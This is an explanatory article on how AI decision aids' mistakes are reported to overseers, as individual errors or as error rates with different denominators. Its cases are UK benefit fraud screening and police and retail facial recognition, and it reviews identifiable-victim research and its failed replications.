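# How AI decision aids should present individual errors and aggregate error rates

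## What is the difference between an individual error and an error rate?

An AI decision aid is a computer system that scores, flags or advises on individual cases while a person makes the decision. Welfare agencies use such systems to pick benefit claims for checking, employers use them to sift job applications, and radiologists use them to find suspect regions on a scan. All of these aids make mistakes, which can be presented as individual errors or as an aggregate error rate. An individual error is one wrong output about a particular case, such as a flag on a claimant who has done nothing wrong. An aggregate error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of cases in a stated group, such as all the claims in a year. People may respond quite differently to the same mistakes depending on which way they are presented.

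Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a decision aid to screen requests for advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first instalment of the benefit Universal Credit. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the tool, the model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who reviews the evidence and approves or declines the payment. The employee does not see the risk score or learn that a model picked the case, and the department mixes in control cases to guard against human bias. Hiding the score is a presentation choice that stops staff from deferring to it or using it to learn how often the model is wrong. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), by November 2026 the department was testing another AI model to choose Universal Credit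 claims for review, again with staff making all the decisions.

### Who reads the errors

An overseer is a person responsible for checking an aid's outputs, either case by case or across the whole system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes several layers of this work. A radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report about one patient is doing real-time oversight. A designer who watches for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as cases change, is doing systemic oversight, which often relies on data from days or weeks of cases. A hospital's compliance officer may respond to patient reports by ordering the developers to retrain the model. The radiologist needs to know whether a particular output is wrong, which can't be determined from an error rate. The designer needs the rate because many problems show up only across many cases.

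The fairness check in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) gives an idea of what the overseer of a whole system reads. It found that the model referred claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but that its referrals in the older group were correct only 0.58 times as often. That is a failure pattern, a describable type of case in which the aid errs unusually often, and nobody could have found it by reading a single file. The department decided to retrain the model. It published the comparison only as ratios, so an outsider can see that the model did worse with older claimants but not how many it wrongly referred. A referral also counted as correct whenever an employee went on to refuse the payment, so a mistaken refusal would count as a success for the model.

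Courts, legislators, journalists and the public see errors from outside and often have less information about them. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, and what proportion had been upheld. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does not use such models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. It gave no error figure for any model. It included the level of benefit fraud, 2.2%, but that figure describes claims, not a tool's mistakes. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee has at least obtained an account of the advances model's effectiveness, in DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). An appeal against a refused payment, by contrast, starts with one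 claimant and may never involve an error rate.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a tool screens 10,000 benefit claims, each from a different person. Of these claims, 100 are fraudulent, and the tool catches 90 of them and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 honest claimants, or 1%.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 99 | 189 |
| Cleared | 10 | 9,801 | 9,811 |
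| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The 99 honest people the tool flagged are false positives, cases it should not have flagged. The 10 fraudulent claims it cleared are false negatives, cases it should have flagged. The tool has therefore made 109 individual errors. The error rate depends on which cell of the table is divided by which total.

| Figure | Calculation | Result | What it measures | Who needs it |
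|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (90 + 9,801) ÷ 10,000 | 98.91% | How often the tool is right across all claims | A manager who wants one overall figure |
| False positive rate | 99 ÷ 9,900 | 1% | The share of honest claimants the tool flags | Honest claimants, and the legislators who represent them |
| False discovery rate | 99 ÷ 189 | 52.4% | The share of flagged claimants who are honest | The official with a flagged file on the desk |
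| False omission rate | 10 ÷ 9,811 | 0.1% | The share of cleared claims that are fraudulent | An auditor deciding how many cleared claims to recheck |

These quantities have other names. In *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, uses "precision" for the share of flagged cases that really are positive. The department's statisticians call this the "true discovery rate". In the example, precision is 90 out of 189, or 47.6%. Precision and the false discovery rate always add up to 100%. Recall is the share of all positive cases that the tool finds, here 90%.

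Accuracy is a poor measure when the condition sought is rare. A tool that cleared all 10,000 claims without checking them would be right about the 9,900 honest claims and wrong about the 100 fraudulent ones. It would be 99% accurate, slightly better than the 98.91% of the tool in the example, but it would detect no fraud. The ICO gives a similar example of an inbox in which 90% of the messages are spam. A filter that labels every message as spam is 90% accurate but lets no genuine message through.

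The false positive rate and the false discovery rate are easy to confuse, and the confusion matters more for the people concerned. The false positive rate here is 1%, which is the 99 wrongly flagged claimants as a share of all honest claimants. The false discovery rate is the same 99 as a share of everyone the tool flagged, and it is more than half. An official who hears only the first figure may conclude that 99 in every 100 flags are correct. Disputes over false alerts from facial recognition depend on a similar choice of denominator.

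The gap between 1% and 52.4% comes from the base rate, which is the share of all examined claims that are fraudulent. Honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging 1% of the honest claimants produces more flags than catching 90% of the fraudulent ones. If 1,000 of the 10,000 claims were fraudulent, the same tool would catch 900 of them and wrongly flag 90 of the 9,000 honest claimants. The false positive rate would still be 1%, but the false discovery rate would fall to 90 out of 990, about 9%. An official who moved between offices with these two base rates would need to treat the same tool's flags very differently.

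An individual error leads to a wrongful outcome only when acting on it harms a person. Suppose that officials review all 189 flagged files, clear 90 of the 99 honest claimants and refuse payment to the other nine. The tool's false positive rate is 1% whatever the officials do, but nine people have gone without money they were entitled to. Claimants who are cleared can also suffer a smaller harm if the review delays their payment. DWP reports that advances its model marked as high-risk and an employee then approved reached claimants a median of one day later than advances that no fraud control had picked out.

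Whether a false positive or a false negative harms the individual depends on what the tool is used for. The ICO points out that when a tool selects job applicants for interview, a false positive wastes some time on an unqualified candidate, while a false negative denies a qualified candidate the chance of a job. In benefit screening, a false positive harms a claimant who is wrongly flagged, while a false negative is a missed fraud that costs public money.

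### Identified and statistical victims

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of why people might respond differently to a person than to a number in his 1968 essay *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) quote its best-known passage in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*. Schelling imagines a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will prolong her life until Christmas. He writes that the post office "will be swamped with nickels and dimes to save her". He then imagines a report that, without a sales tax, the hospitals of Massachusetts will deteriorate and slightly more patients will die of preventable causes. He expects few people to shed a tear or write a cheque in response.

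The girl is an identified victim, a particular person already known or determined to be the one harmed. The hospital patients are statistical victims, people who are expected to be harmed, or counted as harmed, without being singled out.

*The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) explains that Schelling's essay was about how to value public spending that makes death less likely, and was not simply a complaint about the public's indifference to statistics. Schelling thought the worth of a particular human life was not a question for economists, but reductions in risk were easier to value. If cleaner air in a city of one million lowers each resident's chance of premature death by one in 500,000, the policy should save two lives, and economists can ask residents what that small reduction is worth to them without anyone putting a price on a particular person's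 life. An error rate is useful for much the same reason, because an agency cannot choose between two screening tools by considering claimants one at a time.

Jenni and Loewenstein list four differences between identified and statistical victims, beyond whether anyone knows their names. People usually have vivid details about an identified victim. The harm to that victim is usually certain unless someone acts, whereas statistical harm is only probable. The decision about an identified victim usually comes after the event that created the danger, when blame is easier to assign. Finally, an identified victim is the whole of the group at risk, one out of one, while a statistical victim is one among thousands. This last difference bears directly on error rates because it depends on the denominator. The same wrongly flagged claimant can be counted among 99 out of 9,900 or as one out of one.

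A person can be singled out without a photograph or a life story. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) distinguishes determining who the victim is from describing that person. In its experiments, determining the victim without describing them was enough to increase giving. Identifying a person by case number might therefore have some of the same effect as showing their face.

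In the benefits example, the 99 honest claimants are at first a forecast. Once the tool has run, they are specific people, but an overseer who reads "1%" in a quarterly report still doesn't know who they are. If officials refuse one of them payment and that person wins an appeal, the overseer then has an identified victim.

The parallel with Schelling's girl is imperfect because her need is plain to everyone and the donors did not cause it. The 99 honest claimants are mixed in with 90 fraudulent ones and nothing distinguishes them, so somebody has to identify them before sympathy can help them. The agency also caused the harm, which could make its staff more attentive than a donor, or more defensive. Evidence from charity gives reason to suspect that rates make people who oversee an AI less attentive, but it cannot establish that they do.

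The questions are then whether statistics reduce attention to the people a decision aid has wronged, and how to present errors so that overseers keep those people in mind without getting a false picture of the system as a whole.

### Attention, sympathy, reliance and accuracy

Answering these questions requires distinguishing several things that a display might change. Attention is whether the overseer notices that something may be wrong with a case and investigates. Gaube and colleagues break successful monitoring into having the right information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly, and a display can fail at any of these points. Sympathy is concern for the person affected. An official may feel it for every claimant without being able to tell which of them are honest.

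Reliance is what the overseer does with the aid's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. An official over-relies on the tool by refusing an honest claimant because of the flag, and under-relies on it by dismissing the flag on a fraudulent claim. Trust, by contrast, is an attitude, and people sometimes have to rely on a system they distrust.

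Some aids attach a confidence score to each output to help people judge when to rely on it. Confidence is calibrated when the score matches how often the aid is right in cases given that score. For example, about 70 in 100 flags with a confidence of 70% should be correct. But a calibrated score can still be uninformative. If the tool in the example attached a confidence of 48% to all 189 flags, it would be almost perfectly calibrated, but the scores would not help the official tell which 99 claimants were honest.

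People can go from always following a decision aid to never following it with little change in the accuracy of their final decisions. Suppose that officials at first accept all 189 flags, deciding 90 cases correctly and treating 99 honest people as fraudulent. After reading a notice that more than half of the flags are mistaken, they start to reject every one. Over-reliance drops from 99 cases to none, which would look like a large improvement in a study that measured only over-reliance. But the officials now approve 90 fraudulent claims. They make only 9 more correct decisions than before, 99 instead of 90, and are no better at telling a right flag from a wrong one.

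For the 99 claimants the change is still a great improvement, so whether the notice was a good idea depends on how one weighs a wrongly refused payment against a missed fraud. Measuring how often people agree with the aid could not settle that, because it does not distinguish between right and wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis found such a measure in eight of the 22 studies they reviewed, though all 22 also measured appropriate reliance more directly. A more serious limit on this research is that the participants in 20 of the studies were lay people or crowd workers, who had no claimant in front of them and no appeal to answer if they got the case wrong.

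## How can the same false alerts be reported as 0.0003% or 0.48%?

Police use live facial recognition as a decision aid in the street. Cameras scan the faces of people walking past, software compares them with pictures of people the police are looking for, and an officer decides what to do about a possible match. Between September 2024 and September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned 3,147,436 faces. The system raised 2,077 alerts, 10 of which pointed to the wrong person. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reported a false alert rate of 0.0003%, which is 10 divided by the number of faces scanned. Dividing 10 by the number of alerts gives 0.48%, which is about 1,500 times as high.

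### From a face to a stop

The fullest public account of the process is *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, a High Court judgment on a challenge to it (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). Before a deployment, officers put together a watchlist, which can include suspects, people wanted by the courts, people under court orders and missing people. The software turns each watchlist picture into a biometric template, a set of numbers describing the face. It then does the same for everyone who enters the area where the camera can capture reliable images, and scores each face for its similarity to those on the watchlist. A score above a fixed threshold triggers an alert. If there is no alert, the software deletes the passer-by's template at once and blurs the face on the officers' screen.

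After an alert, a trained officer compares the two images and decides whether the match is plausible. Under the force's policy, an alert must not lead automatically to a stop, although the force generally expects officers to approach the person. An alert alone is not supposed to justify an arrest, search or detention. Of the 10 people the system falsely flagged in 2024–25, officers left four alone and mistakenly stopped six, speaking to each for under five minutes. They arrested none.

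The number of false alerts depends heavily on the length of the watchlist and the threshold. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which tested the system for the police in 2023, found that with 10,000 people on the list and a threshold of 0.6, about one face in 6,000 produced a false match. With 1,000 people on the list, it was one in 60,000, because each passer-by could be mistaken for a tenth as many people. The Metropolitan Police's lists averaged 15,537 people between September 2024 and May 2025.

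In July 2024 the force raised the threshold from 0.6 to 0.62 and then to 0.64. From January to 10 September that year, a period mostly before the change, there was one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1% of alerts were false. In the following year, there was about one false alert for every 315,000 faces. The stricter threshold probably accounts for much of the improvement, but it also means that a wanted person whose face scores 0.62 no longer triggers an alert, as they once would have.

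### Who can use which figure

For a passer-by, 0.0003% is the more useful figure. It is very close to the false positive rate, because almost nobody the cameras scan is on the watchlist. Someone who isn't on the list and walks past once has, on average, about a one in 315,000 chance of setting off a false alert. The risk is higher for anyone who closely resembles a person on the list, and for a commuter who passes the cameras every week, it adds up over a year.

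An officer who receives an alert needs to know the false discovery rate, which is 0.48%, or about one false alert in every 208. The rate is low enough to justify taking an alert seriously, but an officer who handles a few hundred alerts should expect to meet someone the system wrongly flagged.

Even a correct match does not always give the police grounds for an arrest. The deployments led to 962 arrests, fewer than half the number of alerts, and the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Some were on the list because officers wanted to check that they were obeying a court order, so the police would count those alerts as successes.

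A legislator deciding whether to allow the system needs the counts behind both rates. In one year the police scanned more than three million faces, made 962 arrests and mistakenly stopped six people. The force has said it will increase deployments. If it scanned ten times as many faces under the same conditions, both percentages would stay the same, but false alerts would rise from 10 to around 100 a year.

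Later figures are similar. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* gives 12 false alerts for 2025, again from more than three million faces. The share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to the South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. The force could have publicised that fall without using the number of faces.

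### A trial with one alert

The British Transport Police, who cover the railways, have been testing the same kind of system at London stations. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that the force spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces but made no arrests directly from the technology. Slashdot's *500K Facial Recognition Scans at UK Stations Yield Zero Arrests* (2026), summarising a Guardian report, adds that the only alert in six months was false. That alert had occurred by June, when Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reported that 330,000 faces had been scanned. In August the British Transport Police's *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations* announced that the trial would run until November.

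Police in Western Australia finished a five-month facial recognition trial in the autumn of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026) reports that the force divided nine incorrect alerts by 1,380,882 faces to get an error rate of 0.00065%, and that the campaign group Civil Liberties Australia disputed that denominator. EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026) gives the number of alerts as 292, which means about 3.1% of alerts were wrong. The police commissioner stressed that nobody was arrested because of a false alert, but all nine led to an interaction with an officer.

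| | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts as a share of faces | False alerts as a share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | 3,147,436 | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.48% |
| Western Australia Police, 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| British Transport Police, 2026 | Over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | Under 0.0002% | 100% |

The railway trial has the lowest false alert rate of the three when the denominator is faces and the highest when it is alerts. Neither ranking deserves much confidence. At the Metropolitan Police's rate, 500,000 faces would produce between one and two false alerts on average, so the trial's single false alert is unremarkable. The trial's 100% rate is also based on only that one alert.

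The difference in correct alerts is more informative. At the Metropolitan Police's rate, the railway cameras would have produced more than 300 correct alerts, but they produced none. Perhaps hardly anyone on the railway watchlist used those stations, or perhaps the system failed to recognise the people who did. The published numbers fit either explanation. Like the benefit tool that cleared every claim, a camera that never raised an alert would have a perfect score if false alerts were measured per face.

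### Eight of the ten people were Black

The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025) reported that eight of the 10 people whom the Metropolitan Police's system falsely flagged in 2024–25 were Black. Big Brother Watch called this disturbing. The force replied that the figure was "based on a very small sample size" and that any demographic imbalances were "not statistically significant".

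A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a result at least this lopsided if the system treated everyone alike. The result depends on what share of the people scanned were Black, which is another choice of denominator. London's overall population is a poor guide to that share because the police choose where to put the cameras. Almost half of the 2025 deployments were in wards with a larger Black population than the London average, according to the South East Londoner. If half of the people scanned were Black, at least eight of 10 false alerts would involve Black people by chance about 5.5% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off for significance. If the share were 30%, this would happen by chance only about once in 600 times.

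A test on ten cases could easily miss even a serious bias. Suppose that half of the people scanned were Black and that the system wrongly flagged them at twice the rate of everyone else. The result would be significant only if at least nine of the ten people falsely flagged were Black, which would happen about one time in ten. The sample is small, as the force says, so it cannot show that the system is fair. Eight cases out of ten do not prove that the software is biased either. If a watchlist contains a disproportionate number of Black people, Black passers-by have more people to be mistaken for, even if the software recognises every group equally well.

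Controlled tests can use many more comparisons. A senior Metropolitan Police official told the High Court that the NPL tests found no statistically significant differences by race or gender, and the claimants did not challenge that description. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* notes that others have disputed the force's reading of the tests. The tests used a threshold, watchlist and faces chosen for the purpose, so equal results in them would not guarantee equal numbers of mistaken stops on the street.

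### Errors that neither rate includes

Both rates leave out false negatives. When a person on the watchlist walks past without an alert, officers have no routine way to notice, because the software deletes the template and blurs the face. Testers can measure false negatives only if they know in advance which people on the watchlist are in the crowd.

Police can also stop people without any alert. Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, told the High Court that she had seen officers stop people near the cameras for covering their faces, and that one officer had called it "suspicious activity". The judges excluded her statement because it concerned how officers applied the policy, which was not the issue before them. If her account is accurate, the system led to stops that no false alert rate would include.

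SmarterArticles' blog post *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) describes how staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket in south London approached a customer, Warren Rajah, took his shopping and told him to leave. The facial recognition system, supplied by Facewatch, had raised an alert about somebody else. Sainsbury's apologised and offered him a £75 voucher, but said that this was "not an issue with the facial recognition technology in use". Facewatch also blamed human error. Rajah had to send Facewatch his passport and a photograph of himself to establish that he was not on the watchlist.

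The companies say the alert was correct, so throwing Rajah out of the shop would not count against the 99.98% accuracy that Facewatch advertises. Facewatch itself judges which matches count as correct. The same post describes a different mistake in Cardiff, where a shop barred Byron Long after accusing him of stealing £75 worth of goods. CCTV showed that on that visit he had bought and paid for a £7 packet of cat treats. The software had recognised the right man, but the accusation attached to his picture was false. A count of people wrongly stopped or excluded, whatever the cause, would include both men.

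### The case of Shaun Thompson

Shaun Thompson is a Black Londoner who volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that tries to keep young people away from violence. On 23 February 2024 he walked past police cameras near London Bridge station, and the system matched him to his brother. The brother was on the watchlist because a court had issued a warrant for his arrest after he allegedly broke his bail conditions. He had been accused of inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson.

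Holgate and Farbey record that the officers doubted they had the right man but still questioned Thompson and made him prove his identity. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened him with arrest. They let him go after checking the police records on his brother and seeing a photograph of Thompson's passport on his phone. According to the South East Londoner, this took 30 minutes. Thompson is not one of the 10 people counted in the 0.0003% figure because he was stopped before the period it covers, in the earlier months of 2024, when there was one false alert for every 33,435 faces. That average badly understates the risk for a man whose brother is on the list.

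Thompson and Carlo took the Metropolitan Police to court in May 2024. The force paid Thompson to settle the part of the claim about the stop, and replaced its policy that September. The claimants then challenged the new policy. They argued that it left officers too free to choose where to put the cameras, which would breach the rights to privacy, free expression and assembly. The policy allows deployments in crime hotspots, which officers can identify partly from "operational experience", and the claimants said this was too vague. They also argued that the police could look for people in places those people had no connection to, while scanning huge numbers of innocent passers-by. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public body that intervened in the case, cited Thompson's experience as evidence that errors have significant consequences.

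The police replied that the rules on why, where and for whom they could use the cameras had to be read together. They said "operational experience" meant the force's collective knowledge, not one officer's hunch, and that a senior officer had to judge each deployment proportionate before it went ahead. The court agreed and dismissed the claim in April 2026. It accepted that a discriminatory policy might be unlawful, but found the claimants' submissions on that point too limited to support that conclusion.

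The error rates did not affect the outcome, because the legal question was whether the policy was clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The judgment does set out the figures for early 2024 with both denominators, which a barrister for the police supplied at the judges' request. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) notes that the claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and that the court was not assessing the merits of the technology. The head of the Metropolitan Police, Mark Rowley, said the judgment showed that "fairness, accuracy and accountability were part of the design", although it made no such finding about accuracy. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, considers that the narrow framing of the challenge left significant questions unanswered.

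One such question is whether a small intrusion matters more when it happens to many people. Holgate and Farbey cite a 2020 Court of Appeal ruling that scanning has a negligible effect on a person whom the police do not stop, and that this effect does not carry more weight because it is repeated across a crowd. The court considered it a matter of "judgment not multiplication". Under the Metropolitan Police's own policy, however, a deployment is less likely to be proportionate the more people's rights it affects. The court was considering people who walk past undisturbed, so its reasoning does not extend to somebody in Thompson's position.

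## Do people care less about victims who are described statistically?

Shaun Thompson's stop led to a court case and press coverage under his name, but the public knows the ten people the same system falsely flagged in 2024–25 only as a number. Psychologists use the term "identifiable victim effect" for the tendency to help a specific victim more than anonymous or statistical ones. Several influential experiments in the 2000s found this effect, but larger, later studies have mostly failed to find it. Nearly all of the research is about charitable giving.

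### Choosing a victim without describing them

A name or a picture gives a donor information about the victim, such as their sex or age, and the donor may be responding to that information. Small and Loewenstein avoided this problem by varying only when the victim was chosen. In their laboratory experiment, 76 students each started with $10 in tokens, and half then lost them in a draw. Each student who kept the tokens could share them with one of the losers, whom they knew only by a number. Some drew that number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards.

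Students who had already drawn a number gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for those who had not yet drawn one. About the same proportion of each group gave nothing. The difference came from large gifts. In the first group, 46% gave away at least half of their money, compared with 19% in the second.

The researchers then tested the idea on 234 people in airports, shopping centres and other public places around Pittsburgh. Each received $5 for filling in a survey, along with a letter asking them to give some of the money to Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes. Every letter described the same four families. Half said that the charity had already chosen which family would get the house, without revealing the choice, and half said that it would choose later. People gave $2.93 on average when the charity had chosen and $2.33 when it had not.

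Both differences were barely statistically significant, and the experiments did not establish why they arose. Small and Loewenstein asked 42 other students to read the Habitat letter and rate their sympathy for the family and their sense of responsibility. The ratings were similar for both versions. The researchers suggested that imagining a donation evokes less emotion than giving real money. This argument has since become important in disputes over failed replications.

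### The girl from Mali and the lesson about bias

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, used a much stronger contrast. They paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 for a survey and invited them to give some of it to the charity Save the Children. Some saw a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and read that she faced severe hunger. Others read statistics, such as the number of children affected by food shortages in Malawi, which was more than three million.

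Half of the participants first read a short lesson about the effect. It explained that people react more strongly to specific people than to statistics, and gave the example of "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a well in Texas. The public sent more than $700,000 for her rescue. The participants' average donations were as follows.

| | Read about Rokia | Read statistics |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
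| Lesson about the effect | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people more consistent, but only by halving donations to the girl, Rokia. Donations to the statistical victims barely changed. The researchers suggested that insight seemed to make people more callous in this situation.

Participants might have taken the lesson as a hint that they were about to give Rokia too much. To check, the researchers told half of another 99 people that the public reacts more strongly to individuals, and the other half that it reacts less strongly to statistics. The wording made no difference. But everyone in that experiment received some form of the lesson, so it did not retest whether the lesson reduces giving.

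The third experiment most closely resembles a screen that shows an individual error beside an error rate. Among 159 people, those who read only about Rokia gave an average of $2.38, those who read only the statistics gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. Adding the statistics to Rokia's story removed most of the extra giving that her story produced on its own. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026), a paper on data visualization, cites this result as evidence that statistics numb empathy.

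In the last experiment, people did either arithmetic problems or a task about their feelings before being asked to donate. Those who did arithmetic gave Rokia $1.19, and those who did the feelings task gave her $2.34. Donations to statistical victims were about $1.50 after either task. Small and colleagues concluded that deliberate thought weakens sympathy for an individual without creating sympathy for statistical victims.

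The evidence about sympathy is weaker than the evidence about donations. In the first experiment, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. Feelings predicted donations more closely among those who read about Rokia without the lesson, a result the researchers called suggestive.

### Four differences between Rokia and the statistics

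Rokia differed from the millions of hungry children in several ways. The charity had already chosen her, donors saw her face, she was one person, and she was the entire group the money was meant to help. Any of these differences might have raised donations, and a decision aid could reproduce some of them without the others.

In *The "identified victim" effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) separated the effect of identifying victims from the effect of their number. Students in Israel read about either one or eight sick children who needed an expensive drug to survive. Some were also given names, ages and a picture. These details considerably increased contributions for the single child but had little effect on contributions for the group. A page with eight photographs might therefore affect readers less than a page with one.

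The size of the group the victims belong to separately affects how much people care. In an example from Small and colleagues, ten deaths in a community of 200 cause great concern, while ten deaths among many millions seem insignificant. Jenni and Loewenstein tested their four possible causes of the identifiable victim effect and found strong support only for this one. Group size can't explain the Pittsburgh result, because the letters described the same four families and promised one house in both cases.

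| What changes | Experiment | Original result | Possible equivalent in a benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether somebody has already chosen the victim | Small and Loewenstein's numbered students | $3.42 against $2.12 | Reporting that a particular claim was wrongly flagged, instead of forecasting that one will be |
| Whether people know anything about the victim | Kogut and Ritov's names, ages and pictures | More money for a single child | Showing a claimant's name or circumstances |
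| Whether the victim is alone | Kogut and Ritov's one child or eight | Identification mattered mainly for one child | Showing one file instead of a list |
| How large a share of a group is harmed | Jenni and Loewenstein's comparison of causes | The best supported of four causes | Reporting 99 of 189 flagged claimants, instead of 99 of 9,900 honest ones |

The effect in the last row does not require an individual victim. If people judge errors by their share of a total, an agency could make the same 99 errors seem more or less serious by choosing a different denominator.

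### What happened when others repeated the experiments

*The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 41 studies. The average correlation between identifying a victim and helping was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. This means identification accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in how much people help. The correlation was even smaller in the largest studies, including one with 12,802 participants where it was 0.004.

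Striking results in small studies and none in large ones are a common sign of publication bias, which arises when journals are more likely to publish positive findings. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the same studies to correct for this bias. According to the summary in Blanke and Twardawski's *The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*, the reanalysis found moderate evidence of publication bias and strong evidence of no average effect. The corrected correlation was 0.002, and the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

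Maier and colleagues also reran the comparison between Rokia and the statistics. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as a failed replication. Identifying the victim accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in donations in the first of the original experiments, but the estimate in the replication was zero, with a margin of error reaching no higher than 0.3%.

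This also undermines the finding about the lesson. Teaching people about the bias supposedly harmed Rokia by removing a gap between her and the statistical victims, which it couldn't have done if there was no gap. The experiment that showed Rokia and the statistics together has the same weakness, so it is poor evidence that an error rate would make an official care less about the person shown beside it.

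Kogut and Ritov's work also failed to replicate, according to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*, which lists one attempt, by Majumder and colleagues in 2024. The 2,003 Americans who completed that online study read about one sick child or eight and said how much of an imagined $5 they would give. Identifying a child, whether alone or in a group, did not change the amount. Nor did it change how much distress or sympathy people reported.

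Majumder and colleagues found that people offered less to children with Russian names, described as Russian, than to children with American names or no names. The difference was small, but it matters for anyone designing a screen for officials, because a name also reveals something about a person's background and could make officials less sympathetic than if the file were anonymous.

Studies disagree about whether people help one victim more readily than many. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis with 13,259 participants, found that people were less willing to help larger groups of victims. But in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, Hart, Lane and Chinn found no difference between charity appeals featuring one victim and those featuring many.

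### Does the effect survive anywhere?

Defenders of the original findings can point out that Majumder and colleagues used imaginary money. Someone who gives up real dollars may feel more than someone who ticks a box, as Small and Loewenstein argued in 2003. Majumder and colleagues also capped the imagined gift at $5. The average answer was about $3 and many people chose the maximum, so the cap may have hidden some differences.

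Imaginary money cannot be the whole explanation, though. Kogut and Ritov found their effect first with hypothetical gifts and then with real ones, and the effect has also failed to appear with real donors. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) reports that a review from VU Amsterdam found the effect did not hold up in field experiments or in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results.

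Another defence is that the effect appears only under certain conditions. The studies in *The identifiable victim effect* found the effect most reliably when an appeal for money showed a photograph of a single child in poverty who bore little responsibility for their situation. *Happy to help—if it's not too sad* (Sabato and Kogut, 2021), co-written by one of the original researchers, found that people in a negative mood gave more to identified victims, while people in a positive mood did not.

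Genevsky, Västfjäll and Slovic, in *Neural Underpinnings of the Identifiable Victim Effect*, found that people gave more to orphans shown in photographs than to those shown in silhouette. Positive rather than negative arousal accounted for the difference. This is slightly at odds with the finding that a good mood weakens the effect, although a person's mood before an appeal is not the same as their reaction to a photograph.

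The effect may well be real for some appeals, such as those with a photograph of a hungry child. A benefits office is very different, because the person in the file is usually an adult, often under suspicion, and the official isn't spending their own money.

### From donors to overseers

A donor can easily see that Rokia, like Schelling's girl, needs help, whereas an official has to work out which flagged claimants are honest. Sympathy alone cannot tell the official who is honest, but paying more attention might help if it leads to a more careful reading of each file. Small and Loewenstein suggested that people think more deeply about specific cases than about abstract ones, but they measured donations, not whether anyone noticed a mistake.

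Stronger feelings do not always change what people do. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports several experiments in which identifying a child made people more emotional but no more willing to donate. In one, a personal letter from the parents of a child with cancer raised emotion but lowered willingness to give, compared with a description of the hospital's work. An agency that tested a new display by asking staff how much they cared could easily mistake stronger feelings for better decisions.

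In the same experiments, "unit asking" worked better. Donors were asked what they would give to help one child before being asked about the whole group. Lake lists it among the techniques that have replicated. Overseers could similarly judge one wrongly flagged case before seeing the yearly total, but the donation results don't show whether this would make their judgments more accurate.

The comparison with charity works better for managers than for officials who handle individual claims. An official is already looking at a particular claimant's file, so there is no statistical victim to replace with an identified one. A manager who reads that the tool wrongly flagged 99 people knows that harm may have occurred and must decide how much to spend on rechecking files or retraining the model. That is closer to a donor's choice, although the manager also has a duty to correct the agency's own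 mistakes.

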